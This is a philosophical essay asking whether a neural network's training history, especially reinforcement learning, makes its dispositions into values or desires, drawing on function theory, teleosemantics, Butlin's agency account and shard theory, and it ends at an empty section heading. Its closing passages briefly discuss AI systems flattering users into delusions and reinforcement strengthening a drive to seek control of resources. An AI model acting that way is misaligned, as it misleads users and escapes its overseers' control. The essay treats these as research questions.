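# Training History and Selection as a Criterion for What a Neural Network Values

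## What does it mean for something to have a purpose because of its history?

Researchers often describe artificial neural networks as wanting or valuing things, and philosophers disagree about what would make such a description true. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets through many small corrections. The trained network has dispositions, which are stable tendencies to produce certain outputs in certain conditions. A value is a disposition that makes some outcome count as success or failure for the system that has it, though what else a value requires is disputed. According to the etiological criterion (etiology is the study of causes), whether a disposition is a value, or what is valued, depends on how the disposition came about. For neural networks, the proposal is that a disposition counts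 as a value because training, above all reinforcement learning, selected it for producing some outcome, whereas a regularity left over from the statistics of text does not count.

Suppose a language model nearly always ends its answers to health questions with the advice to see a doctor. It may do so because web pages about symptoms very often end with that advice, and the model learned to continue text as those pages do, reproducing the frequency. Or the tendency may have grown in a later stage of training, when the developers had people score the model's answers and adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Answers with the advice scored better, so the model gave it more often. In both cases, the same sentence could appear in the transcripts at the same rate.

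Someone might still call only the reinforced tendency a value, because the two tendencies have different explanations. When reinforcement produced the tendency, the model now gives the advice partly because giving it received a higher score. When text frequencies produced it, the effects of the model's own advice played no part, and the advice would appear just as often if it had never pleased or helped anybody. The people who wrote the web pages no doubt had purposes, but those purposes were theirs. On this view, the advice learned from text frequencies is a statistical artifact, a regularity that no process selected for its effects.

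The proposal borrows from older work on purposes in nature. According to Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, one of the most powerful ideas in modern philosophy of mind is that an entity's history of learning or selection can set the standards of success for what it does. The idea began with biological organs, where its strengths and difficulties are easiest to see.

### Selected effects

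A heart regularly pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Both effects can be useful, since doctors with stethoscopes rely on the sound, but biologists hold that the heart is for pumping and that the thumping is a side effect. According to the selected-effects theory of function, a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection kept or copied the trait in the past. Animals whose hearts pumped blood survived and left offspring with similar hearts, whereas thumping is not thought to have helped any animal reproduce.

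The philosopher Justin Garson (2024) describes a puzzle that the theory solves. Biologists explain zebras' stripes by saying that stripes deter biting flies, which seems to explain a cause by its own effect. But in earlier generations, stripes deterred flies, so striped zebras reproduced more than stripeless ones, and that history is part of why there are striped zebras today.

Larry Wright's article "Functions" (1973) gave this line of thought its first developed defence by a philosopher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* has his formula in the version of his 1976 book. The function of X is Z if and only if

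- Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
- X is there because it does Z.

Wright wanted one formula for organs and for tools, and one that a creationist could accept as readily as a Darwinian, so he left open what kind of process the word "because" stands for. This left the formula open to counterexamples. In "Wright on Functions" (1976), Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist whose hose leaks chlorine gas, which knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak releases gas, and it is still there because it releases gas, since otherwise the scientist would have closed it. By Wright's formula, then, the leak has the function of releasing gas, which is absurd. Wright later conceded a similar case, in which a man grips an electrified pole and the current prevents him from letting go. Wright's formula implies that the function of the man's grip is to let the current through him. Wright responded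 by requiring that the consequence be a "virtue", which for natural selection means an adaptive consequence.

The formula has a second defect, which matters more for the question of values. Its first condition requires that X actually have Z as a consequence. A heart too diseased to pump fails this condition, so under the formula it has no function and cannot be called defective.

Repairs by Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander deal with both problems by moving the effect into the past and specifying the process. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) roughly summarises a definition that takes up two chapters of her 1984 book. An item A has the "proper function" F if it was copied, directly or through other copies, from earlier items that performed F partly because of the copied properties, and if A exists because they performed F. A can also derive its proper function from a device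 whose job is to bring about F, and which normally does so by producing things like A. A then has the function F even if bad conditions led the device to produce an A that cannot do F. Millikan means the definition to cover learned behaviour, customs, words and tools as well as organs. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) proposes a definition for physiology alone. The function of a body part is whatever parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors, and their relatives, pass on their genes, and so led natural selection to favour the genotype responsible for the part.

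Boorse's leak meets neither definition, because it has no genotype and is not a copy of earlier leaks that persisted by gassing scientists. Neither definition requires the present item to be able to perform its function, so a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood.

Millikan and Neander disagree about what sort of claim they are making when they define a thing's function as the effect it was selected for. An obvious objection is that William Harvey, who worked out in the seventeenth century what the heart does, had never heard of natural selection, so he could hardly have meant "selected effect" when he spoke of its function. Millikan answers that she is not analysing what people mean. Her definition is a theoretical one, like the statement that water is H2O, which was true before any chemist knew it. Neander thinks Millikan gives up too much and that conceptual analysis of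 biologists' usage supports the theory. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, regards much of the work after 1973 as refinement of Wright's idea, but Millikan denies any overlap between her analysis and his because, she says, Wright's "because" is not a plain causal statement about the past.

Neander's definition mentions genes and Millikan's mentions copies, so neither fits a trained network without further argument. Garson defends a wider theory, on which a trait's function is an activity that caused the trait's differential reproduction or differential retention in a population. His example of retention is an infant who finds that a piercing cry brings its father sooner than a softer one. Reinforcement strengthens the piercing cry over its rivals, and Garson holds that this is enough to give the cry a new function, though nothing has had offspring. But the wider theory again faces cases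 like the leak. Hard rocks on a beach last longer than soft ones because they are hard, but nobody thinks that the purpose of hardness is to resist erosion. Garson relies on the phrase "in a population" to exclude such cases.

A penguin's flippers are not for flight, although the forelimbs of its distant ancestors were. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore tie a trait's function to recent selection, including selection that maintains the trait by weeding out harmful mutations. This matters for a system that goes through several kinds of training in succession, because an early stage may have shaped a tendency that a later stage maintains for a different effect.

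### Selection for and selection of

A process of selection usually keeps many properties at once, and only some of them explain why it kept what it did. Elliott Sober illustrated this in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a toy. It is a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs, with holes that get smaller from each disc to the one below. When the toy is shaken with balls of various sizes inside, the smallest balls end up at the bottom. All the balls of one size have the same colour, and the smallest are green, so shaking also brings the green balls to the bottom. They get there because they are small, so there is selection *for* smallness but only selection *of* green.

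Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, defines "selection of" and "selection for" a trait in living things. There is selection of a trait T when individuals with T have a higher average fitness than those without it. There is selection for T when having T causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. The first definition describes a correlation and the second a cause, so one can in principle tell them apart by breaking the correlation, for example by painting a large ball green, shaking again, and seeing where it stops.

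The same question arises about the language model. Suppose the answers that advised seeing a doctor were also longer than the others, so reinforcement made both the advice and long answers more common. If the raters were responding to the advice, training selected for advice, and answers became longer as a side effect. If the raters liked thoroughness and took length as a sign of it, training may have selected for length, and the advice became more common as a side effect. One could find out by giving the raters short answers that contain the advice and long ones that do not.

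Jerry Fodor, the target of Sober's paper, doubted that there are facts in nature about which trait was selected for. He argued that when two traits always occur together, selection for one and not the other would require either a mind that does the selecting or laws about which traits are fitter, and that neither exists. Sober replies that these facts are causal and need no mind. Fodor had granted that the shape of the holes in a sorting machine settles what the machine sorts for, and Sober asks why mechanisms in the wild should not settle it in the same way. When a network is trained, the procedure that computes the reward takes the place of the holes. Anyone can inspect that procedure if it is a short program, but if it is the judgement of several hundred raters, there may be a fact about what was selected for that is hard to discover.

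Sober's distinction between selection for and selection of does not settle every case. When one effect leads to another, as pumping leads to the supply of oxygen, both are causes of survival, and there was selection for both. Philosophers dispute how much the distinction helps in such cases. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* argues that the usual appeal to it and the best-known criticism of that appeal both misuse Sober's analysis.

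A property that selection brings along without selecting for it is a by-product, which biologists often call a spandrel. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin introduced the term in 1979, referring to the tapering triangular spaces that are unavoidable when a builder sets a dome on rounded arches. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the arches around them. The thump of the heart is a spandrel. Hearts that pump the way ours do also make a noise, so the thump has a history of selection, but it has no selected effect.

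Spandrels and statistical artifacts are easy to confuse, but in a network they have different sources. The length of the reinforced answers, if it merely accompanied the advice, is a spandrel, a by-product of reinforcement. The advice of the model that learned from web pages alone is a statistical artifact, because reinforcement played no part in producing it. Defenders of the etiological criterion will deny that either is a value, but they will need different evidence for each. They must show that reinforcement affected the spandrel only because something else was earning the reward, and that it never affected the artifact at all.

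### What history adds to a regularity

The argument for defining a thing's purpose by its history is that its present behaviour alone provides no standard by which it can fail. But history is an inconvenient basis for a theory of purpose because it cannot be observed in the object, and many philosophers would prefer to identify purposes from what a thing does now.

For Millikan, the mark of having a purpose is that a thing can fail to fulfil it. A can opener that cannot open a can is still a can opener, and a diseased heart still has the function of pumping. On Garson's account, a trait's history alone determines whether it has a function and which one, while its present dispositions alone determine whether it can perform that function. A trait can therefore have a function that it cannot perform, which is what we call a malfunction.

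The main rival theory, due to Robert Cummins, defines the function of a part as its contribution to some capacity of a larger system. This is a legitimate notion, and engineers who say that a group of units in a network functions as an edge detector are probably using it. But it also gives clouds the function of making rain in the water cycle. Clouds have no purpose, as Millikan observes, and a cloud that doesn't rain has not failed at anything. Garson accepts that scientists use "function" in both senses, but holds that only the historical sense allows for malfunction.

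What things of a kind usually do is not a reliable standard for when one of them has failed, because a trait can have a function that it rarely performs or that few animals share. A typical mating display may fail to attract a mate, even though attracting one is its function. Some male ruffs, a wading bird, mimic females. They make up about 1 per cent of the males, but Garson points out that their unusual features still have functions. Adding that the thing must be in "normal conditions" doesn't solve the problem, because we still need to decide which conditions are normal. Millikan imagines that somebody throws every mouse except one, called Amos, into outer space. If normal conditions are the ones in which mice on average find themselves, then the main thing Amos is disposed to do in normal conditions is explode. She argues that to say which conditions are relevant for a mouse, we have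 to look at those in which the dispositions of mice actually helped them to survive.

The model that gives its advice because web pages do might include it in nineteen answers out of twenty. The twentieth answer is unusual, but it hasn't failed at anything, because there was no outcome the other nineteen were supposed to bring about. If reinforcement instead built the tendency by rewarding some effect of the advice, then an answer that includes the advice without having that effect has fallen short, even if most answers do. The first model's training also set a standard, since it penalised bad predictions of text, but that standard concerns how well a prediction matches a page, not what the advice does to the person who asks.

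According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standards that come with functions are descriptive. The fact that a heart is for pumping does not, without further premises, imply anything about what anyone ought to do. Similarly, a history that made some outcome count as success for a network would not show that the outcome is good, or that people have a reason to help the network reach it.

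### Three stages of training

Most large language models go through three kinds of training, usually in the order given here. Each kind makes the network's tendencies depend on different things.

In *pretraining*, the network processes an enormous quantity of existing text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. This error is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The training procedure then changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The network's predictions don't change the text that follows. The result is a *base model*, which can continue almost any kind of document but has had no training in answering questions helpfully.

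*Supervised fine-tuning* applies the same arithmetic to a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text, typically questions with example answers written by people or other models. The network learns to produce similar answers. Butlin notes that in supervised learning in general, the feedback specifies the correct output for each input, and the network's outputs do not affect later inputs. Pretraining shares both features, with the next token of the text serving as the correct output. A model might also pick up the advice to see a doctor at this stage, simply because the example answers contained it.

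In *reinforcement learning*, the network generates an answer and receives a numerical reward for it. The reward may come from human raters, from a second network that imitates their ratings, or from an automatic check such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The procedure then changes the weights so that outputs with high reward become more likely and outputs with low reward less likely. The reward grades the network's answer but does not contain the right one. An output can also become more likely because of what it leads to. Butlin's example is a system that learned to play Atari games from the score alone. A move may add nothing to the score and still be necessary to reach the part of the game where the high scores are, and the learning method passes credit for the later points back to the earlier move.

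In practice, different stages of training shape the same tendency. Reinforcement can strengthen only behavior that the network already produces at least occasionally, and when reinforcement begins, that behavior comes from pretraining and fine-tuning. If reward leads a model to give certain advice regularly, the model very often gave that advice occasionally beforehand, because the advice appears on web pages. This resembles evolution, in which mutation supplies variants and selection sorts them, but it takes more argument to show that training really is a process of selection.

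### Necessary, sufficient, or decisive for content

The etiological criterion can mean three different things, and an objection to one of them may leave the others standing.

The first claim is that selection is *necessary*, so that no disposition is a value unless some process selected it for one of its effects. This excludes statistical artifacts. Butlin makes a related argument that a system needs a history of learning or selection of a particular kind to have a goal, and so to be an agent. A drawback of the claim is that two systems alike in every present respect can differ in their values. Millikan accepts the parallel result for functions. She holds that if a chance collision of molecules formed an exact double of a living person, the thing in its chest would not be for pumping blood. Donald Davidson's "Swampman" is the best-known double of this sort.

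The second claim is that selection is *sufficient*, so that any disposition selected for an effect is a value. This is hard to believe as it stands. Hearts have selected effects and can perform well or badly, but, as Butlin notes, a heart is not an agent, and few people would say that it values circulation. Getting from functions to values requires a further condition, either on the kind of selection or on the disposition's role in the system, and theories of desire differ over what to add.

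The third claim is that history *fixes what is valued*. Suppose the model's tendency to send people to the doctor is a value. The model might value the health of the person who asks, the approval of whoever reads the answer, or merely the presence of a sentence recommending a doctor. According to the third claim, the outcome for which training selected the tendency determines which of these the model values. A philosopher can accept this and reject the second claim, because the third claim leaves the question of which dispositions are values to some other test. The third claim is harder to separate from the first. If every value must be a value of something, and only a history of selection can determine what that is, then a disposition without such a history cannot be a value. Someone who accepts the third claim but rejects the first has to limit the third to dispositions with a history of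 selection and allow that others may get their objects in some different way.

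## How do philosophers get from a history of selection to goals and desires?

Natural selection gave the heart a function without giving it any desires, so a theory that explains desires by selection has to add something. David Papineau, who developed his theory in the 1980s at the same time as Millikan, starts from a mind that already works by beliefs and desires, and uses selection to explain what each desire is a desire for.

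### What satisfies a desire

Papineau starts from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role between perception and behaviour. On this view, a desire is an internal state that combines with beliefs to produce action. In the chapter *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, he argues that this explains how desires move people to act but not why a desire is for anything outside the head.

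Papineau holds that a desire is for the effect that its biological purpose is to produce. He understands purposes historically, meaning that some process of selection favoured the desire, or strictly speaking the ability to form desires of that type, because such desires produced that effect. This explains why a desire is not for everything it brings about. If somebody wants an ice cream and walks to the shop in the rain to buy one, the desire leads to wet shoes and less money as well as an ice cream, but the person wanted only the ice cream. Wet shoes never helped to keep anybody's desire for ice cream in existence, so they are not part of what satisfies it.

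Papineau allows that selection within one lifetime, and not only evolution, can give a desire its purpose. This could account for a desire for ice cream, which nobody's distant ancestors ate. Papineau also mentions a pigeon that presses a bar to get food. If it presses because food followed earlier presses, then the selection happened through the pigeon's own learning. On Papineau's theory, a network without ancestors could therefore have desires, provided that its internal states worked as desires.

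Beliefs get their content indirectly, because a belief such as the belief that grass is green has no particular result of its own. In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau says that the job of a belief is to prompt actions that will satisfy the person's current desires if a certain condition holds, and that this condition is what the person believes. Someone who wants ice cream and goes to the fridge believes that there is ice cream in the fridge, because going there will satisfy their desire only if there is. So a mistake about what a system desires would lead to mistakes about what it believes.

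Papineau thinks that evolved desires can aim at food, warmth and sex rather than offspring because our ancestors could seldom work out the best way to reproduce, whereas they could work out how to get these things, which usually helped. But the desire for sex spread because sex led to conception and children, so those are among its selected effects too, which makes it harder to say what the desire is for. Papineau borrows an answer from Neander. If a runner's muscles receive no oxygen, her lungs have failed to achieve one of their effects, but the fault may lie in her heart. One function belongs to the lungs alone, and failure at that function shows that the lungs themselves are defective. Similarly, sex that leads to no child does not show a defect in the desire, so sex is what satisfies the desire.

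Millikan's theory can give stranger results. She holds that the content of an internal state depends on the systems that use it, and on how the state had to match the world for that use to be beneficial in the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection from Paul Pietroski, who imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy seeing red, so every morning they climb a hill to see the rising sun or some flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads solely because the climbers escape them. It seems natural to say that these kimu want to see red, but Millikan's theory implies that their brain state represents the absence of snorf and that they have no desire to see red.

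Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk up to it. Millikan still accepts the implication that the kimu want to avoid snorf. Price, another defender of the selection view, argues that a desire to avoid snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than a desire to watch the sunrise. Price's argument seems wrong, since people climb hills to watch sunrises, and a desire to avoid snorf does not explain the walk to the flag. A trained network could be in the same position as the kimu if it was rewarded for something that its inputs never showed.

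Papineau's theory also has trouble with desires that lack the right history of selection. Probably nobody has ever wanted to dance around a magnolia tree with two carrots for horns. The first person to want this would have a desire that had never produced anything, so the theory seems to give it no object. A desire for rain tomorrow cannot make it rain, so it cannot have been selected for doing so. A desire to smoke does produce smoking, but it probably wasn't selected for that. Papineau can reply that people build new desires out of concepts, such as dancing and carrots, that got their content from older desires and beliefs. But he would then have to explain why some desires get their content from their parts and others from the selection of the whole desire.

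This all concerns creatures that have beliefs and desires. Papineau concludes that if an organism has only simpler states, we can assign contents to them only relative to a larger biological system, and the same state may have different contents relative to different systems. So even if everyone agreed on which effect training selected a network's disposition for, Papineau could still deny that the disposition was a desire.

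### The bird and the red pellets

Fred Dretske asked what makes a piece of behaviour an action in the first place. His answer was that thought controls it, and that it takes learning to put thought in control. As Butlin sets out the theory, a system's output is an action only if

- some internal state of the system is correlated with a feature of its environment,
- the system learns to produce that kind of output when it is in that state, and
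- it learns this partly because the state is correlated with that feature.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at some, and they taste good. It learns to peck when its visual system is in that state. It would not have learned this if the state had occurred at random, because pecking would then have brought food no more often than usual. Learning has recruited the state to indicate red pellets. Dretske would say that the bird now thinks there are red pellets in front of it, and that it pecks because of what it thinks.

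The learning requirement is meant to exclude things that respond selectively to their surroundings without acting. A thermostat has a state that correlates with low temperature and switches on the heating, but its designer made that connection. Evolution made the connection in the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Daniel Dennett objected that it's unclear why learning should make a difference that evolution and design cannot. Butlin suggests that agents need some independence from the information that went into their initial form, but admits that this isn't a full justification.

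The bird's learning also depended on its hunger, since a full bird would learn little from the same pellets. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske says that hunger is roughly an internal state that makes food reinforcing, so that whatever the animal does to get food becomes more likely. On his account, this is what makes hunger a desire for food.

### Desire as what drives learning

Timothy Schroeder developed a similar idea into a full theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). The three faces are the motivation to get what one desires, pleasure in getting it, and its role as a reward. According to Schroeder's reward theory of desire, only the last is essential. Tan defends the theory in *Can machines have desires?* and applies it to computer programs. On this theory, to desire something is to be disposed to treat it as a reward, which means that representing it as having happened produces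 a learning signal. This signal changes the system's dispositions so that it is better placed to get the same thing again.

Tan cites a 1991 study by Lamb and colleagues against the view that desire is fundamentally a feeling of pleasure. Hospitalised heroin addicts could earn a dose of morphine by pressing a lever three thousand times in forty-five minutes. They did so for doses as low as 3.75 milligrams, which they rated as worthless, but not for a salt solution. This is some evidence that people can work for a reward that gives them no pleasure. It isn't evidence against the view that desire is motivation, because pressing a lever three thousand times clearly shows motivation.

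Tan's argument against that view relies on Galen Strawson's imaginary "Weather Watchers", creatures that cannot move but have rich feelings about the weather, with hope on sunny days and despair on cloudy ones. If sunshine is a reward for them, then reward does not consist in making behaviour more likely, since they have no behaviour. Someone who explains desire by motivation could deny that sunshine is a reward for them, or say that they wish for it but cannot act on the wish.

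A 2001 experiment by Bao, Chan and Merzenich provides more direct evidence from the brain. Rats heard a tone and then received stimulation in the brain regions that release dopamine. Their auditory cortex reorganised to process that frequency better, but this did not happen when the experimenters blocked the dopamine receptors there. The signal therefore does more than strengthen actions, since it also altered perception. This supports Schroeder's view that reward works through a learning signal, though it leaves open whether everything we would call a desire works this way.

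Tan concludes that programs trained by actor-critic learning can plausibly have desires. In such a program, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how well things are going, and the program learns from the difference between that estimate and what happens. To have desires, the program must also represent things as rewards. Tan argues that it does, using a version of teleosemantics, the theory that what a state represents depends on its function. A history of selection therefore helps determine what a state represents, but the state is a desire because of its present effect on learning.

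On a strict reading of the reward theory, it is unclear what desires a language model could still have after release. Developers usually fix a model's weights before releasing it, so it no longer learns from reward as it did during training. Even during training, a separate program often calculates the reward, so one could argue that the learning signal belongs to the developers' equipment and that the network is merely what the signal changes.

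### Why an image classifier is not an agent

In 1993, Dretske wrote that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and an artificial thing cannot be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in artificial networks in his own book. Butlin argues that too many machines in fact meet Dretske's conditions.

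His example is AlexNet, a 2012 network trained on labelled images to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. After training, some pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda". Training connected the pattern to that output because the pattern correlated with pandas, so weights that made the connection got better results. AlexNet meets all of Dretske's conditions, so its labelling of a panda should be an action. But AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. It has the function of classifying images, much as a heart has the function of pumping blood.

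A critic could accept that AlexNet is a very simple agent, and Butlin has no knock-down argument against that. He appeals to the naturalness of saying that image classifiers and spam filters are not agents while reinforcement learners are, and then offers a principle that explains the difference. According to his "instrumental view", an entity is an agent if and only if

- at least some of its outputs depend selectively on its inputs because of a process that involves learning, and
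- this process is sensitive to instrumental value.

A process is sensitive to instrumental value if information about how outputs change later inputs influences it, and if its function is to promote a specific form of feedback over episodes. An episode is one run of interaction, such as a single game.

The two conditions have to work together, so Butlin requires that the system learn to produce its outputs because they help later. A robot programmed with an efficient route through one maze moves in ways that help it later, but it hasn't learned to. AlexNet has learned, but its label for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. Even if it did, AlexNet couldn't learn to exploit the effect, because its training compares each output only with the correct label for the current picture.

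### How an early action gets credit for a later reward

Butlin illustrates this with Q-learning, the method behind the Atari-playing system DQN. For each situation s and each possible action a, the system has an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow in total if it takes that action there. After acting, it calculates an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action available there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the error is positive, the action turned out better than estimated, so the system raises Q(s, a) by the error times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate moves by half the error.

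Suppose a game has two steps. Opening a door earns nothing but leads into a room, where picking up a coin earns 10 points and ends the game. Let the learning rate be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let the estimated values of both actions start at zero. The first time through, opening the door produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its value stays at zero. Picking up the coin produces an error of 10, so its value rises to 5. The second time, because picking up the coin has a value of 5, the error for opening the door is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. The value of opening the door rises to 2.25, even though that action has never earned a point.

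| Times through the game | Value of opening the door | Value of picking up the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| very many | close to 9 | close to 10 |

Now suppose the player could instead pick up a sweet at the start, which earns 3 points and ends the game. The sweet's value can never rise above 3, so after going through the door three times, the system gives opening it a higher value. It will come to prefer an action that earns no points itself over one that does, provided it tries the door often enough, which is why such systems usually take some actions at random. If γ were zero, the value of opening the door would stay at zero, and the system would take the sweet every time.

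The system opens the door because opening the door led to the coin. This explanation has the same form as the one for the zebra's stripes, but here the effect is a change in what the system itself encounters next. The term γQ(s′, a′) passes the coin's value back to the action of opening the door, and AlexNet's training has no counterpart to it.

### Which learners have goals

Algorithms other than Q-learning can also meet Butlin's condition. R-Max builds tables of what each action leads to and how much reward each situation gives, then looks several steps ahead and chooses the action that starts the best sequence. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems which use a model of their environment to search forward like this are capable of something that may reasonably be called action for reasons. Monte Carlo control, a cruder method, plays many whole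 episodes, records how much reward followed each action, and afterwards favours actions with a high average reward. Such a system need not represent the outcomes of its actions, but those outcomes still affect the averages, so Butlin counts it as an agent.

He excludes two kinds of system that textbooks discuss alongside these. The first is a planner that works out the best policy from a complete model of its environment supplied by a programmer, so it has learned nothing. The second is a system that faces a "multi-armed bandit", a problem like choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. It can learn from reward which machine pays best, but pulling one arm does not change the situation it faces next, so it has no later effects to exploit.

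A language model that is rewarded for advising people to see a doctor faces a bandit problem if we treat its whole answer as one output and the next question is unrelated to it. Training on that problem would not give the model a goal. But a model produces its answer token by token, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A reward for the finished answer can then make an early token more likely because of what it made possible later, much as Monte Carlo control credits an early move with the final score. Butlin says that a language model can produce one output for the sake of later ones only if its training let outputs affect later inputs and it has a way of evaluating whole sequences. He mentions InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, but does not say whether it is an agent. That seems to depend on whether we count tokens or whole answers as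 its outputs, unless training ran over whole conversations, because then whole answers would also affect later inputs.

Butlin prefers to say that agents are things that perform actions, and that an output is an action if the right kind of learning explains it. A system then becomes an agent gradually during training and remains one after its developers fix its weights. An alternative is to say that a system is an agent as long as it can learn, which would make a new, untrained system an agent but not a finished one. Butlin's result is more convenient for released language models than the reward theory's, because the history that matters to him is not lost when learning stops. His view also commits him to denying that a network trained to copy a reinforcement learner's behaviour must share its goals.

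### Functions of parts and goals of whole systems

To connect agency with functions, Butlin describes what natural selection and learning from feedback have in common. In both, there is

- an entity with features that the process preserves or modifies, which is a population in evolution and a single system in learning,
- an environment,
- inputs from the environment to the entity,
- outputs that affect the environment, with the entity's features determining which outputs follow which inputs, and
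- feedback from the environment, which determines which features persist.

A process with these five elements can give rise to norms, a word Butlin uses to mean only standards of success or correctness. When a feature persists because of an effect it had, producing that effect becomes its function. If a network in the door game learns to detect coins because doing so led to points, the detector's function is to detect coins, and it malfunctions if it responds to buttons.

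Boorse's leaking hose shows that not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. Butlin does not offer a general principle to exclude such cases. He follows Nicholas Shea, who lists natural selection and learning from feedback as separate sources of functions, on the grounds that both produce complex systems that reliably bring about outcomes. Butlin adds that capacities to learn come from evolution or from designers, so learning itself has a function, unlike the leak. This makes it more reasonable to attribute functions to the results of learning, but it does not explain exactly why the leak has no function.

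A system needs more than the five elements to have goals. In reinforcement learning, the feedback includes both the reward and the next input. The system stores information about which inputs and rewards follow which outputs, and uses it to change its own features by rules that make greater reward more likely in most environments. We can then explain some of its outputs by their contribution to reward over an episode. Butlin attributes the goal to the whole system because only the whole system interacts with the environment over an episode, by producing a sequence of outputs. The coin detector is a part that responds to what is in front of it, and its function is what it contributes to the whole system's behavior.

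This explains fairly clearly why hearts lack desires, but its notion of a goal is thin. Butlin says that it does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act in a goal-directed way rather than out of habit, and he has since proposed further conditions for desire. He also suggests that it would count in the proposal's favour if it implied that most animals are agents while most plants, populations and organs are not, but he does not test whether it does. The proposal most naturally attributes to a reinforcement learner the goal of greater reward, whereas Papineau would look for some particular result that the desire was for.

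### Values as the products of reinforcement

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's *The shard theory of human values* (2022), published on the AI Alignment Forum, relies on reinforcement much more directly. A 2022 summary with the same title from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner then worked, gives their definition of values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making (“shards”) formed by reinforcement events". For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre becomes active. This strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and makes them apply more widely. The person now has a tendency towards friendship that operates in similar situations.

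On this theory, what a person values depends on which thoughts reward has strengthened, and the person doesn't come to value the activity of the reward centre itself. In another of Pope and Turner's examples, a baby who likes juice learns to grab the pouch, and later to move around in search of it. As with opening the door in Q-learning, a later reward strengthens the searching, but here the result is a tendency to seek juice rather than an estimate of future reward. *Shard Theory*, an overview written within the research programme, describes the programme as a study of how reinforcement schedules relate to learned values in both humans and artificial systems.

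Pope and Turner mainly want to explain how values form. But taken literally, their definition makes reinforcement part of what a value is, so a tendency that arose in any other way could not be a value. The definition also seems to include too much. Tan describes B. F. Skinner's 1948 experiment, in which caged pigeons received food at regular intervals whatever they did. One bird took to circling its cage because it had been doing that when the food came. Reinforcement events formed the circling, and the cage sets it off, so it appears to qualify as a shard. On Papineau's theory, circling does not have the purpose of getting food, because it never got any. Pope and Turner could say that the bird values food and circles by mistake. That seems right, but then reinforcement alone does not distinguish a value from a means.

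*shard theory is it true for humans* (2024) assesses whether shard theory is true of humans by comparing it with what psychologists and neuroscientists know about learning. Its emphasis on context fits well with conditioning, but the theory does not address top-down influences, which may make value learning in the brain less local. For example, someone might stop wanting meat after reading about a slaughterhouse, without ever having had a bad meal. If a belief can change many tendencies at once, a person's reinforcement history will be a poor guide to what they value.

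### Selected to be useful

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning is a form of selection but denies that it gives AI systems values of their own. He traces values to the need of living things to constantly produce their own components, since they die if they stop. Those that failed to keep this going left no descendants, so the survivors have inherited a drive to maintain themselves, along with mechanisms that reject bad options before they can do harm. For example, an animal's sense of taste makes it spit out a bitter berry that would otherwise have killed it. Heylighen uses Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selectors" for such mechanisms, which select in place of natural selection, and regards human values as a large hierarchy of them.

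A language model does not produce its own components, and if the electricity fails, it stops until the data centre's staff restore the supply. Users' demands determine which models last, so selection has favoured usefulness to people over survival. Reinforcement learning speeds this up because developers need not wait for the market to eliminate a poor model. Heylighen concludes that AI systems have "acquired preferences" but lack "inherent values".

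Heylighen's dispute with Papineau and Butlin is smaller than it looks. Heylighen defines values in general as systematic preferences, and he allows that AI systems have those. He denies that anything matters to the system itself, because nothing that happens in a conversation can threaten or support its existence. Papineau's theory does not require a desire to affect survival. Our desire for ice cream may do nothing for our survival, but on his theory it still has a satisfaction condition, because learning selected it for a result. Heylighen could reply that the learning only worked because evolution had already given us a taste for sugar and fat, whereas a network's reward comes from its developers. That is a difference in where the standard of success comes from, but it does not show that the network has no standard. If training selected a model's responses for satisfying users, Papineau's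 theory would allow satisfying users to be what the model desires, provided the model has desires at all.

Heylighen also argues that we should not worry that AI systems will want to enslave or exterminate us, because animals got their drive to dominate from competing for resources and nothing in AI training would produce such a drive. He thinks AI systems are more likely to flatter their users, sometimes to the point of encouraging delusions. But as the door game shows, a system can learn an action that earns no reward itself if the action makes later reward possible. If controlling more resources helped a system finish its tasks, reinforcement could also strengthen its tendency to seek that control, even though the system had never competed to survive.

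## Is training a neural network a process of selection?

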